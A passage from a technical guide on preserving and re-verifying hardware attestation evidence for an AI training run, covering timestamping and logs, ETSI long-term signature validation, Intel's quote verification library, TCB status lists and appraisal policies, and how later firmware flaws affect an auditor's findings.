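2. It gives every daily tree 4,096 slots, fills the unused ones with random data and assigns devices to slots at random. Each proof from report to daily root then has 12 hashes, whatever the size of the run.
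3. It logs one root every day of the year, including days without training, and starts well before the run. Outsiders then cannot tell when a run begins or ends.
4. It submits at a fixed time, so a restart or an extra round does not show.
5. It signs all entries with one key that it has publicly linked to its name, and uses a neutral subject such as "daily record". Sigstore's usual method can put an employee's email address in the certificate, so a dedicated key is better.

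Signing under an anonymous key would hide more, but it would also let the company keep ten anonymous series of entries and show the auditor only the one that looked best.

The auditor receives the schedule, the random numbers and the reports, so she can check everything. The public learns only that the company logs one hash a day.

### Timestamp, log or both

For the example run, the company should use both timestamps and a log. It gets its two timestamps right after each round, then logs a daily root that covers the reports and the timestamp tokens. It also archives the proofs, tree heads and log keys, and renews their timestamps on the same schedule as everything else, because Laurie and colleagues do not allow a log to change its signature or hash algorithm during its life.

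| | Timestamp only | Log only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a report | From authorities with no stake in the audit | Depends on the log, and Rekor version 2 gives none | From the authorities, with the log as a cross-check |
| Report deleted afterwards | May go unnoticed | Leaves a hash without a file | Leaves a hash without a file |
| Different archives for different auditors | Possible | Ruled out if enough witnesses are honest | Ruled out if enough witnesses are honest |
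| Report never submitted | Unnoticed | Noticed only if the schedule required it | Noticed only if the schedule required it |
| Best suited to | An auditor who receives a copy of each report during the run | Records for which order and completeness matter more than exact dates | An audit years later by someone not yet chosen |

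## Verifying a report after its certificates have expired

On 1 March 2031, a program that checks the archived reports against the current date will reject many of them, because their certificates and lists will have expired. Anyone who keeps electronically signed contracts for decades has the same problem, and the rules for long-term electronic signatures solve most of it.

### The shell and chain models

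A certificate check depends on which dates the checker compares. ETSI, a European standards body, defines two models in its standard for checking electronic signatures, EN 319 102-1. The definitions appear in ETSI's *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2021), a draft of that standard:

- In the **shell model**, every certificate in the chain has to be valid at one given time, which the checker supplies.
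- In the **chain model**, each authority's certificate has to be valid when the authority used it to issue the next one, and the signer's certificate has to be valid at the moment of signing.

Suppose Intel issued server 12 a seven-year device certificate on 20 February 2024. The server signed a quote on 15 November 2025, and the auditor checks it on 1 March 2031. Under the shell model, evaluated as of the audit date, the quote fails because the device certificate expired nine days earlier. Under the chain model, it passes because the device certificate was valid when the server signed the quote, and Intel's higher certificates were valid when Intel used them.

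*Validity Models of Electronic Signatures and Their Enforcement in Practice* (Baier and Karatsiolis, 2010) also covers a modified shell model, which requires every certificate in the chain to have been valid on the signing date. This model also accepts server 12's quote. It differs from the chain model only when an authority's certificate expires before one it issued. If Intel issued a seven-year device certificate in June 2027 under the intermediate certificate that expires in May 2033, a quote signed in January 2034 would pass the chain model and fail the modified shell model.

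The modified shell model is safer for an audit. By January 2034, Intel may no longer be protecting the key of its expired intermediate certificate. Someone who stole that key could issue a device certificate backdated to 2027, and the chain model would accept it unless the auditor also required proof that the certificate existed earlier.

Software differs in which validation models it offers. DSS, a European open-source library for checking signatures, uses the shell model by default, according to HARICA's *Uses of Enum Class*. HARICA's *Enum Class ValidationModel* lists the chain model and a hybrid as alternatives. The auditor should write down which model she used, since an auditor using a different one could get the opposite answer from the same files.

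Both the chain model and the modified shell model need the signing date, which can be hard to establish even in a national system. Mets and Parsovs (2019) argue in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* that Estonia's scheme does not reliably prove when somebody signed a document, although the law requires this. In the example, the timestamp tokens supply the date.

### How ETSI validates an old signature

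ETSI's procedure relies on proof of existence, which it defines as evidence that an object existed at a specific date or time. The procedure can return TOTAL-PASSED, TOTAL-FAILED or INDETERMINATE. A signature whose certificate has expired or been revoked is first classified as INDETERMINATE, often with a code ending in NO_POE ("no proof of existence"). Proof that the signature predates the expiry or revocation can then change the result to TOTAL-PASSED.

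The procedure starts from today and moves the checking time back only as far as it must:

1. Set the checking time to now.
2. Take the certificate directly below the root. Find revocation data that its issuer published before the checking time, with proof that both the data and the certificate existed by then. If there is none, stop with INDETERMINATE.
3. If the issuer has revoked the certificate, move the checking time back to the revocation date. Under the chain model, do this only if the reason was a stolen key or is unknown.
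4. If the issuer has not revoked the certificate but the revocation data is too old for the policy, move the checking time back to the data's issue date.
5. If an algorithm has become weak, move the checking time back to the last date when it was reliable.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each certificate down to the signer's.
7. Accept the signature if it provably existed by the final checking time. If the signer's certificate has expired, the signature must also have existed before the expiry date.

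The intermediate certificate changes nothing for server 12's quote, because the auditor can download a fresh revocation list from Intel's root. The device certificate is harder to check because Intel published its current device list after that certificate expired. ETSI does not normally accept such a list, since an issuer may drop expired certificates from it. The 2031 list could therefore omit the device certificate even if it had been revoked.

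The latest usable list is the one the company saved and stamped after the run, say on 2 April 2026. Server 12 is not on it, but the list is almost five years old, so the checking time moves back to that date. The quote passes because it already existed on 15 November 2025.

The company could improve on this with little extra work by saving and timestamping the device revocation list every March, when it checks its timestamp authorities. With a list from March 2030, the auditor would need to set the checking time back only to that month, and would know that Intel had not revoked the certificate by then.

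### Revocation after the signature

Suppose instead that Intel revoked server 12's certificate on 10 June 2028. The checking time moves back to that day, and the quote still passes because it existed two and a half years earlier. If the only timestamp dated from 2030, the result would stay INDETERMINATE, because the server could have signed the quote before or after the revocation.

If an intermediate certificate has been revoked, ETSI also requires proof that the device revocation data existed before that revocation, because someone who stole the intermediate authority's key could forge revocation lists as well as device certificates. In a worked example, a timestamp that covers only the signature is not enough, but an archive timestamp that also covers the revocation lists produces TOTAL-PASSED.

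ETSI's *Disposition of Comments EN 319102 1v0120* (2015) gives the reason in a reply to a reviewer: a signature timestamp covers only the signature value, not the certificate or its revocation status. The example company meets the requirement because each of its hash trees covers both the reports and their collateral.

The timestamp authority signed only the root of the hash tree, so the timestamp dates the files indirectly, through their hashes. ETSI allows this if the hash existed at the earlier date, the hash function is still reliable and the file exists now. If the hash function has since become weak, the date can still be verified if the hash tree was renewed while the function was reliable.

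| Long-term signature | Example archive |
|---|---|
| Signed document | The quote's header and body |
| Signer's certificate | The device certificate, plus the signed statement about the attestation key |
| Revocation data | Intel's root and device lists, NVIDIA's signed answers |
| Signature and archive timestamps | The tokens for each round, and their renewals |
| Validation policy | The appraisal policy |
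| No equivalent | TCB status lists and reference values |

ETSI's *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2024), the published edition, keeps the same sections on past validation. ETSI (2024) lists 17 detailed changes in that edition, so an auditor should work from it rather than the 2021 draft. EU rules for qualified validation services, published on EUR-Lex, also refer to the 2024 edition.

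### Where attestation reports differ from signatures

ETSI's validation procedure has no step for checking a TCB status. A certificate is either in good standing or revoked on a given date, but on 15 February 2026 the same firmware could be UpToDate under one Intel list and OutOfDate under another. An OutOfDate status does not show who holds the key, so checking the report as of an earlier date would not answer the auditor's question.

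The closest equivalent is ETSI's rule for weak algorithms, which assumes that nobody could exploit the weakness before experts declared the algorithm unsafe. That assumption is less safe for firmware, because a flaw exists from the day the vendor releases the module, and somebody may find it long before the vendor does. The auditor should therefore record the TCB status as a separate result instead of using it to choose the checking time.

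ETSI also assumes that the owner controlled the signing key until the revocation date. This is usually reasonable for a person who signs contracts, because that person has good reason to protect the key. It is not a safe assumption about the example company, so the revocation date does not show when the key stopped being trustworthy.

A certificate can also be newer than the signature it supports, because a server's key exists inside the chip before anyone requests a certificate for it. ETSI's validation procedure returns FAILED, with the code NOT_YET_VALID, if a signature existed before its certificate's issue date. If the company lost a device certificate and Intel issued another for the same key in 2027, the procedure would fail a genuine quote from 2025. The auditor can still accept the quote if the new certificate contains the right public key and the timestamps prove the quote's date,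 but she should record the exception.

### The auditor's procedure

The auditor checks each report twice. The historical pass uses the data and date from the run, and the current pass uses everything known in 2031. She works on a computer with no network connection, downloads current data on another computer, and copies it across. For server 12's quote she does the following:

1. **Check the timestamps.** She verifies both evidence records, including the renewals, and takes the later of the two original times. The result is T, 12:00:01 UTC on 15 November 2025.
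2. **Check the log.** She rebuilds the daily root, verifies its inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures, and confirms that it is entry 15, as the company's schedule requires.
3. **Fix the date.** The nonces place the quote between the previous round's timestamp and T, and she uses T as the checking date. If Intel released a new list inside that window, she tries the lists from before and after the release.
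4. **Load the archived collateral.** She compares each file's hash with the hash stamped in 2025, then verifies the file's signature using Intel and NVIDIA roots from an independent source.
5. **Run the historical pass.** She verifies the quote and the eight GPU reports as of T, recomputes the hash in REPORTDATA, and applies the reference values and policy from that day.
6. **Run the current pass.** She verifies the same reports with today's date and the latest lists, revocation data and reference values.
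7. **Keep both results.** She saves them with the input files, the list numbers and the software versions, then signs and timestamps the whole record.

The table shows likely results for three fifth-generation Xeon servers, assuming the rest of their firmware was current.

| Quote | Historical pass | Current pass |
|---|---|---|
| Server 12, 15 November 2025, module 1.5.16 | UpToDate under lists 18, 19 and 20 | Probably OutOfDate |
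| Server 60, 20 February 2026, module 1.5.16 | UpToDate under lists 18, 19 and 20, OutOfDate under list 21 | Probably OutOfDate |
| Server 61, 20 February 2026, module 1.5.24 | UpToDate under all four lists | Probably OutOfDate |

The auditor would lose information by keeping a single verdict, because only the historical pass separates server 60, which missed an available fix, from the other two, and only the current pass covers flaws that Intel disclosed after the run. What a worse current result means for the old report depends on the flaw or key leak behind it.

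### Using Intel's verification library

Intel (2025) documents a function called `tee_verify_quote`, which handles both SGX and TDX quotes. The auditor calls it twice:

| Parameter | Historical pass | Current pass |
|---|---|---|
| `p_quote` | Server 12's quote | The same quote |
| `p_quote_collateral` | Archived files from 15 November 2025, including list 20 | Files downloaded on 1 March 2031 |
| `expiration_check_date` | 1763208001, which is T in seconds since the start of 1970 | 1930132800, which is noon UTC on 1 March 2031 |
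| `p_collateral_expiration_status` (output) | Should be 0 | May be non-zero, since the device certificate has expired |
| `p_quote_verification_result` (output) | Should be OK | Probably OUT_OF_DATE |

Intel expects the caller to have a trusted source of the current time or a fixed threshold date built into the program. Its manual does not describe supplying a date from a timestamp, but the parameter accepts any date, and a proven past date suits the historical pass.

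The alternative is to supply today's date and ignore the expiration status, which Intel (2023) permits for callers who want a longer grace period. That would hide whether the company was using stale data. On 1 March 2031, a list that expired in October 2025 and one that expired in December 2025 both produce a non-zero status. With T as the date, only the October list does, because it had already expired by then.

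Leaving `p_quote_collateral` empty can easily give a wrong answer, because the library then tries to fetch the collateral itself. On a connected computer, it could get the 2031 lists and report a server that was fully patched in 2025 as out of date.

The expiration status would not expose this mistake, because a list that ends on 31 March 2031 had not expired in November 2025. Without a connection, the library should return an error. The auditor should also ask for the optional supplemental data, which includes the number of the list the library used. That number should be 20 for server 12's historical pass with the early list.

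The expiration status covers all the collateral at once, so it does not identify which file has expired. It is also non-zero whenever the function fails for another reason. The auditor should therefore read the return code before the status, and check the dates of each certificate and revocation list separately.

These errors are the most likely ones with an old archive:

| Error | Likely cause |
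|---|---|
| `SGX_QL_UNABLE_TO_GET_COLLATERAL` | The collateral parameter was empty, and the library could not fetch the files |
| `SGX_QL_PLATFORM_LIB_UNAVAILABLE` | The collateral parameter was empty, and the software that fetches the files is missing |
| `SGX_QL_TCBINFO_MISMATCH` | The status list is for another type of processor |
| `SGX_QL_TCBINFO_CHAIN_ERROR` | The archive has the wrong signing certificate for the list |
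| `SGX_QL_QEIDENTITY_MISMATCH` | The quoting enclave file does not match the enclave that signed the quote |
| `SGX_QL_PCK_CERT_CHAIN_ERROR` | The device certificate chain is incomplete, or Intel has revoked a certificate |
| `SGX_QL_QUOTE_FORMAT_UNSUPPORTED` | This release of the library cannot read the quote |
| `SGX_QL_ERROR_QVL_QVE_MISMATCH` | The computer has parts from two different releases |

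A later revocation should affect only the current pass. Intel's rule against more lenient policies for revoked keys makes sense for a program deciding whether to trust a server now. The auditor should record the failure, then use ETSI's reasoning to decide whether the revocation also applies to a quote that existed before it.

If the result is OUT_OF_DATE, the auditor can use the supplemental data to work out which security advisories were still open, without looking up each firmware version. The data includes a date for the server's firmware level, and the server had the fixes for every advisory Intel published on or before that date.

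The library can also produce its result inside an SGX enclave, with a hash that covers the quote, the checking date and the verdict. Only another enclave on the same computer can check that enclave's report directly, so the auditor still needs to sign her own record.

### AMD and NVIDIA

For an AMD server, the auditor can check the certificate chain with the cryptography toolkit OpenSSL. Its `-attime` option accepts a date in the same format as Intel's parameter. She then checks the report's signature with the public key in the chip certificate.

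The option works as expected with a chip certificate that the company saved in 2025. If she asks AMD for a new one in 2031, its validity starts in 2031, so a check as of 2025 will fail. She should check a new certificate as of the day she receives it, and rely on the timestamp for the report's date.

AMD's key service has no equivalent of Intel's status lists, so the auditor has to set her own minimum firmware versions and compare the version numbers in the report with them. She can base these minimums on AMD's security bulletins up to T for the historical pass, and on all of the bulletins for the current pass.

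NVIDIA has no exact equivalent of Intel's date parameter, because its usual check involves live queries to an online service. The historical pass therefore has three parts:

- The auditor checks the GPU's certificate chain as of T, which OpenSSL can do.
- She verifies the signatures on the saved revocation answers and confirms that T falls within their dates.
- She verifies the archived manifests as of T and compares their reference values with the GPU reports.

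If the company saved a version of NVIDIA's program that works offline, the auditor can run it on an isolated computer with the clock set to T. For the current pass, she queries NVIDIA's services as usual, if they still cover that generation of GPU.

### Changes in the verifier

Two releases of a verifier can give different results for the same report and collateral. Intel's library, for example, left out some advisories before release 1.24. Intel says that an update to its lists on 12 November 2024 revealed the error. The library might show only five of a server's seven advisories, omitting INTEL-SA-01036 and INTEL-SA-01099.

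Intel could not release a corrected library quickly, so it changed the data. For fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, it copied the missing advisory numbers into a part of the list that the old library did read. This corrected some results and introduced errors in others:

| What was out of date | Advisories shown with the changed data | Advisories shown without it |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module only | Some missing | Some missing |
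| Everything except the TDX module | Some repeated | Correct |
| Both | Correct | Some missing |

Server 60 is in the first row because only its TDX module was out of date, so an old release would report too few advisories for it. A corrected library could still show repeated advisories when it reads an archived list that contains Intel's changed data.

When two results disagree, the auditor can find the cause by running both releases on both sets of data:

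| | Archived collateral | Current collateral |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 release | Should reproduce the company's result | Shows the effect of new data alone |
| 2031 release | Shows the effect of new software alone | Gives the current result |

This comparison requires a copy of the old release that still runs. Source code may not be enough in 2031, because a compiler or library it depends on may no longer be available. The company should save a complete virtual machine image with the verifier, its libraries and its settings, and include the image's hash in a stamped tree during the run.

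The old release will probably have known security holes by 2031, and the files it reads come from the company under audit, so the auditor should run it in a disposable virtual machine without a network connection. Programs that check new reports have the same risk. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that verifiers commonly rely on large C and C++ libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate-reading code has in the past let attackers run their own programs.

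Their design moves hardware-specific code out of the verifier. The machine that produces a report supplies a small WebAssembly program to check it, or a reference to one. WebAssembly is a portable program format that runs in a restricted environment, or sandbox, on any computer with a compatible runtime. The verifier runs the program in the sandbox, applies its own policy to the output, and signs a result that includes the program's hash.

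Sadri Sinaki and colleagues designed TrustMee so that a verifier can support new hardware without having to trust more code. It also suits an archive, because each report could be stored with the exact program that checked it, and a computer in 2031 would need only a WebAssembly runtime to run that program. The company should store the program itself, since a download link may stop working, and should test it offline in case it fetches certificates over the network.

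TrustMee does not show that the program is correct. In the example, the company under audit would supply the program, so the auditor needs the expected hash from Intel or another independent source, or a signature from a developer she trusts. A preserved program also keeps any bugs it has, including any like the advisory error. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built programs for AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and SGX, and two software attestation schemes, but none for NVIDIA's GPU reports, which make up most of each round.

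## Re-appraising old reports when a firmware flaw is found

In the current pass, the auditor will probably find that all 15,360 quotes in the archive come from out-of-date firmware. Their signatures are still good, because a flaw in the TDX module or the microcode does not necessarily expose the keys that sign quotes. She has to decide whether the firmware was acceptable under the rules at the time, and whether a flaw found since then undermines what the company wants the quotes to prove.

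Whether a server followed the company's update rules and whether its measurements can be trusted are separate questions. A server that missed an update in February 2026 may have broken the rules, but the missing fix might only prevent crashes and have no bearing on the training. Another server may have had every update installed and still contained an unknown flaw that let its owner falsify the measurements.

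### What each status means

Each row of an Intel status list describes one TCB level and gives it one of seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The server has every fix that this list enforces | Checks for flaws disclosed later |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but some flaws need a fix in the protected software | Inspects the archived virtual machine image |
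| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a hardware setting may leave the server exposed | Asks for the server's settings |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | Does both |
| OutOfDate | The server lacks at least one enforced fix | Finds out what the fix was for |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The server lacks a fix and may also need a different setting | Does both |
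| Revoked | Intel no longer considers the platform trustworthy | Rejects the quote in the current pass, and investigates when and why Intel revoked it |

A fully patched server can therefore have a status other than UpToDate. The causes Intel lists for SGX include hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, and an unlocked voltage control. Intel's collateral also cannot show whether the protected software includes its own fixes, so the auditor has to check the image.

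TDX modules have a separate status, which is UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked. Intel's guide to its appraisal software also lists the result TDRelaunchAdvised. As its name suggests, this result means that restarting the trust domain is advised, which could matter for a server that received a new module while running.

When the status is not UpToDate, the row can also list the numbers of the advisories that explain why. Most refer to security advisories, such as INTEL-SA-01397. Numbers that begin with INTEL-DOC refer to notices, such as the one about the end of servicing updates.

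### Matching one quote to a row

To find a server's status, the auditor reads the processor type from the device certificate and opens the list for that type. She then follows the matching algorithm that Intel publishes, starting with the first row:

1. Compare the sixteen SVNs in the device certificate with the sixteen in the row.
2. Compare the SVN of the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), the Intel program that certifies the attestation key.
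3. Compare the SVNs in the quote's TEE_TCB_SVN field. If the field's second byte is 1 or more, as it is for 1.5 modules, skip the first two bytes.
4. If every number is at least as high as the row requires, take the row's status and date. Otherwise, try the next row. If no row matches, Intel does not support that firmware level.
5. For a 1.5 module, find the separate list for that module version. Take the first row whose SVN is no higher than the first byte of TEE_TCB_SVN.

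The table checks server 60's quote of 20 February 2026 against list 21. The first three requirements come from Intel's sample list. The module SVNs and dates are invented to fit recovery 21.

| Check | Server 60 | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificate SVNs | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2, then zeros | The same | Met |
| PCE SVN | 11 | 11 | Met |
| TEE_TCB_SVN from the third byte | 1, then zeros | The same | Met, so the platform is UpToDate |
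| Module row dated 11 February 2026 | 5 | 6 | Not met |
| Module row dated 13 August 2025 | 5 | 5 | Met, so the module is OutOfDate |

The quote counts as out of date because the module is out of date, even though everything else is current. The auditor also checks the signer and other identifying fields of the quoting enclave, and then the enclave's SVN.

A match shows the minimum firmware the server had, not its exact version. Suppose server 60's PCE SVN had been 9. The first row of Intel's sample, dated 10 November 2021, requires 11, and the second, dated 4 January 2018, requires 5, so the server would match the second. It would get the 2018 date even if it had most of the fixes released between those dates.

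### The date attached to a TCB level

According to the manual for Intel's verification library, a TCB level includes the fixes for every advisory affecting the TCB that was released on or before the level's date. The auditor can therefore check for a particular fix by comparing the advisory's release date with the level's date.

Intel released INTEL-SA-01397 on 10 February 2026. In the example, Server 61's module is dated 11 February, so it has the fix. Server 60's module level is dated August 2025, so it may lack the fix.

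The rule was written for SGX, and there are several details to watch:

- **Equal dates.** The definition covers advisories released on the level's date, but elsewhere the manual treats a server as possibly vulnerable when the two dates are the same. Intel may avoid such ties in practice. It disclosed a flaw called Downfall on 8 August 2023, and the list for one type of Xeon dated the fixed level 9 August. If the dates are equal, the auditor should check the advisory numbers in the row.
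- **Changing dates.** If a recovery requires no new firmware for a processor, Intel keeps the current row and gives it a later date. The same firmware can therefore have one date in list 20 and another in list 21. The later date covers more advisories, so she should use the newest list that still has the row.
- **Several components.** The platform, module and quoting enclave each have a date. Intel's appraisal guide uses the earlier of the platform and quoting enclave dates, and she should include the module's date in the comparison too.
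- **Unaffected servers.** An old date does not prove that a server had a flaw. INTEL-SA-01379, for example, concerns Xeon 6 processors, so it does not apply to the fifth-generation Xeons in the example.

Intel's process changes only the dates of current rows. Once a row becomes OutOfDate, its date should stay the same, so a list from 2031 can still show the last recovery that the 2025 firmware satisfied.

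The status depends on both the date and which advisories the list enforces. A level is UpToDate if the list enforces no fix from a later advisory. A standard list usually enforces fixes a year after the early list does, so server 60 could be UpToDate under list 18 in February 2026 even though its level dates from 2024.

### Flaws that nobody had disclosed yet

On 15 November 2025, server 12's module was UpToDate, although it already contained the flaws that Intel fixed in February.

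Intel and the researcher who found Downfall kept it secret for nearly a year before the announcement. One of the flaws in INTEL-SA-01397 is CVE-2025-30513, so Intel probably reserved that identifier in 2025, perhaps before the training run began. Anyone who found the same flaw independently could have used it before Intel announced it.

The February update did not solve the problem either, because the flaws Intel disclosed in August 2026 also affect server 61's newer module. Every quote in the archive therefore comes from a module with at least one flaw that Intel has since disclosed.

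An archived UpToDate status shows only that the server had the fixes Intel was enforcing on that list. This is enough to establish that the server met the rules of the time. To judge how later flaws affect the report, the auditor needs to know what each flaw allowed an attacker to do.

### Grace periods and rival policies

A grace period is the time a server may go without a new fix before a verifier rejects it. Intel's earlier attestation service applied a single grace period to everyone, although some software vendors wanted a longer one and others wanted none. The current system lets each verifier set its own.

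Intel applies new requirements in its Trust Authority service as soon as it publishes them, so a cloud provider's customers may need a grace period to keep their services running while the provider updates its machines.

An auditor who rejects an old report does not interrupt anything, so avoiding interruption is not a reason for her to allow a grace period in her own decision. She still needs the grace period to judge whether the company patched quickly enough during the run.

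Intel's *Appraisal Engine Developer Guide* (2024) describes several policies, and the Trust Authority documentation adds another. The table applies them to server 60's quote as of 20 February 2026, using the example dates.

| Policy | Reason for it | Server 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: UpToDate, with no expired collateral | The server should have every available fix | Fails under list 21, passes under list 20 |
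| Platform grace period: the level's date is at most 120 days old | The owner needs time to patch | Fails, since the period ended on 11 December |
| Collateral grace period: the list may have expired up to 90 days ago | The owner chooses to keep using an older list | Passes under list 20 |
| Minimum list number: 20 or higher | The owner has to patch up to a particular recovery | Passes under list 20 |
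| Seven months: the status is current, or the level's date is recent | The cloud provider can stay on one level for a while | Passes until 13 March |
| Rejected advisory: INTEL-SA-01397 must not be open | The verifier cares about a particular flaw | Fails under list 21 |

The same server passes some appraisal policies and fails others on the same day, so the company should log its policy before the run. Otherwise, it could afterwards choose a policy that the server passes.

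According to a comment in Intel's sample code for the seven-month policy, a server needs both a current status and a recent date, but the code accepts either one. The accompanying text describes the same rule as the code. Under this policy, Intel accepts UpToDate, SWHardeningNeeded and the two other statuses for current firmware.

A seven-month period gives the company less than seven months to patch, because it starts at the level's date, not when the next fix comes out. Server 60's module level is dated 13 August 2025, and recovery 21 became public on 10 February 2026, so the company would have had 31 days to patch.

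The 120-day policy is even harder to meet. Intel's formula adds the grace period to the level's date and rejects the server if the result is earlier than the current time. Read literally, the formula would reject a fully patched server in January 2026, before the next fix existed. A fairer rule for an archive would start the grace period on the day Intel released the missing fix.

The minimum list number has a different weakness, because it describes the list and not the server. Intel's example accepts OutOfDate, so a server with very old firmware could pass if the verifier checked it against list 21. To enforce recovery 20, the auditor should require an UpToDate result under list 20 or later.

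Policies based on advisories need a complete list of advisory numbers. The older releases of Intel's library that omit TDX module advisories could leave out INTEL-SA-01397 and let server 60 pass. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) also disclosed a flaw in its TDX verification library that can leave customers with too little detail to check a platform's security. The auditor should compare the library's output with the advisory numbers in the signed list.

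A policy can also name the advisories it allows and reject any others. By 2031, the advisory list for an old Xeon may include INTEL-DOC-10000, which is a servicing notice, not a flaw. If the policy does not allow that number, every quote will fail.

The auditor should apply whichever policy she uses for the rules of the time as of T, the proven date of the quote. If she runs the seven-month policy in 2031 with the current date instead, it will probably reject the entire archive, including quotes from servers that the company patched on the first day. Intel advises against accepting a Revoked status under any of these policies.

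### Reject and rerun

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. It describes how a developer can prove something about private source code without showing it to anyone. A program inside a protected environment runs checks on the code, and the hardware signs a report that links the results to the code's hash. A related method does the same for a build, linking the source code to the finished program.

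If a vulnerability leads to a TCB recovery and the vendor revokes the affected firmware version, reports from that version fail verification. The developer then has to repeat the build or audit on updated hardware and get a new report.

This is a sensible rule for a short job. Imamura's test program checks a Python script for syntax errors and common security problems, which takes little computing. The developer still has the script, and nobody has to judge how serious the vulnerability was or whether someone exploited it. Like the auditor in the example, Imamura assumes that the developer might cheat.

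On Intel hardware, a recovery normally makes the old level OutOfDate, not Revoked, so a verifier following the rule has to decide whether OutOfDate is enough to require a rerun.

If repeating a build produces a program that differs from the old one by even a single bit, the measurement changes and the developer has to deploy the new version. Imamura recommends reproducible builds, which give an identical program each time, so that only the report needs replacing.

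A training run has both problems on a much larger scale:

- **Cost.** The example run used 1,024 GPUs for 120 days, or about 2.9 million GPU-hours. If each of the roughly ten recoveries expected before March 2031 affected the servers, repeating the run every time would take about 29 million.
- **Time.** At two recoveries a year, a four-month rerun that started right after one recovery would finish only two months before the next.
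- **A different model.** Small differences in arithmetic and timing across many GPUs usually give slightly different weights. The new reports would describe the new model, while customers were still using the old one.
- **Old hardware.** Once the processors reach the end of their servicing lifetime, no firmware update can give them a positive status.

The company can instead repeat a small part of the run. The auditor picks one day at random, and the company loads the checkpoint from the start of that day and trains to the next one. This takes 24,576 GPU-hours, less than 1 percent of the original run. The archive already contains timestamped hashes of both checkpoints, so the company cannot prepare special checkpoints for the test.

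A partial rerun of the training does not rely on the old firmware, so it is useful when the auditor no longer trusts the measurements. The company needs the original checkpoints, data and random settings to do it. The auditor also has to allow for small differences in the result, which could hide small changes to the training.

### Deciding by what the flaw allows

A flaw's severity score is a poor guide for an audit because it measures the danger to ordinary users. Intel scored the Xeon 6 flaw in INTEL-SA-01379 at 7.0 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker needs a privileged account, special internal knowledge and access to System Management Mode, a processor mode that the firmware uses. These requirements lower the score, but a company that owns the servers already has some of this access.

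The auditor should instead ask what the flaw lets an attacker do, what access the attack needs and who runs the servers. In the table, "remote" means that software can carry out the attack without anyone touching the hardware. The verdicts apply to quotes signed after the flaw became public.

| The flaw allows | Access | A neutral provider runs the servers | The company under audit runs the servers |
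|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets | Remote or physical | Accept | Accept |
| Altering the computation | Remote | Accept, unless the attack works from inside the trust domain | Accept the measurements, but check the result with a partial rerun |
| Altering the computation | Physical | Accept | Accept the measurements, but check the result with a partial rerun |
| Altering the measurements | Remote | Accept, unless the attack works from inside the trust domain | Reject as proof of which software ran |
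| Altering the measurements | Physical | Accept | Reject as proof of which software ran |

A flaw that lets an attacker read secrets could expose the model's weights, which matters to the company but does not change which software trained the model. One example is the Xeon 6 flaw in INTEL-SA-01404, whose severity score includes an effect on confidentiality but none on integrity. Such a flaw can still undermine the evidence in two cases. If the secret is a key that signs attestation reports, the auditor has to treat the quote as a possible forgery. If REPORTDATA contains a public key and the matching private key signs the training logs, anyone who reads the private key can forge the logs. The second case does not apply to the example company, which puts a hash in REPORTDATA.

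If a flaw let someone alter the computation, the measurements still show which software the server loaded. But they could have changed the program's memory while it ran, for example to add training data the company did not declare.

If the flaw lets someone alter the measurements, the quote may list approved software while the server runs something else. The auditor can still use the quote as evidence of the server's identity and, with its timestamp, of the date.

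The middle column is more lenient because a neutral provider has no reason to help the company cheat. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware, and considers cloud providers natural candidates because interested parties cannot easily reach the providers' machines.

Some remote attacks remain possible when a company rents its servers, because the company still controls the software inside its own trust domain. One of the flaws from August 2026, CVE-2026-20885, involves an attack from inside the trust domain. For attacks that work from there, the auditor should use the last column even when a cloud provider runs the servers.

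The auditor can usually accept quotes from before the disclosure if nothing else looks wrong, but should record that the attack was possible.

Whether this leniency is justified depends on who is under suspicion. An ordinary company is unlikely to have found an unpublished flaw in a TDX module. Intelligence agencies look for such flaws, so a government that checks another government's training run should apply the table to earlier quotes as well.

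### The example run after recovery 21

Recovery 21 fixed several flaws in the TDX module. INTEL-SA-01397 (Intel, 2026) describes CVE-2025-30513, a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. The flaw may let an attacker who controls the hypervisor gain privileges that the module should deny.

Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Intel TDX module* (2026) reports that exploiting the flaw requires local access and high privileges, but the attack is not complex and needs no special conditions. The possible effect on both confidentiality and integrity is high, and nobody had reported an exploit. Intel rated its advisory high, while Cybersecurity Help rated all six flaws in its bulletin low. The access requirements are no obstacle in the audit, because the company runs the hypervisor.

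A high effect on integrity could mean that an attacker can alter the computation, the measurements or both. The TDX module records the measurements of every trust domain, so the auditor should assume an attacker could alter both unless Intel publishes enough detail to rule that out. An attack through the hypervisor counts as remote in the decision table. If the company owns the servers, the auditor should therefore not accept quotes signed after the disclosure as proof of which software ran.

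The finding for each group of quotes then depends on the date and on whether the company patched on 10 February:

| Quotes | Number | Acceptable at the time? | Flaws already public at the time | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November to 9 February, module 1.5.16 | 12,928 | Yes | None of those fixed in recovery 21 or disclosed in August 2026 | Accept, and record that an unpublished attack was possible |
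| 10 to 28 February, if patched to 1.5.24 | 2,432 | Yes | None of those disclosed in August 2026 | Accept, with the same note |
| 10 to 28 February, if still on 1.5.16 | 2,432 | Depends on the policy | Those fixed in recovery 21 | Accept as evidence of the servers and dates, but not of the software |

Without the patch, therefore, the auditor cannot rely on the attestations for the last 19 days of the run.

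A seven-month policy would accept the unpatched servers, and the company could fairly claim to have followed its own rules. The auditor can agree and still refuse to treat those servers' quotes as proof of which software ran. For other evidence, the company could repeat all 19 days of training, which would take about 467,000 GPU-hours, or repeat one or two days that the auditor picks at random.

The GPU reports from those days are still useful. Each GPU signs its own report with its own key, so a flaw in Intel's module does not change the GPU's identity or firmware measurements. The reports can show which GPUs responded each day, but not what the software in the trust domain ran on them.

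## Judging old reports when signing keys have been extracted

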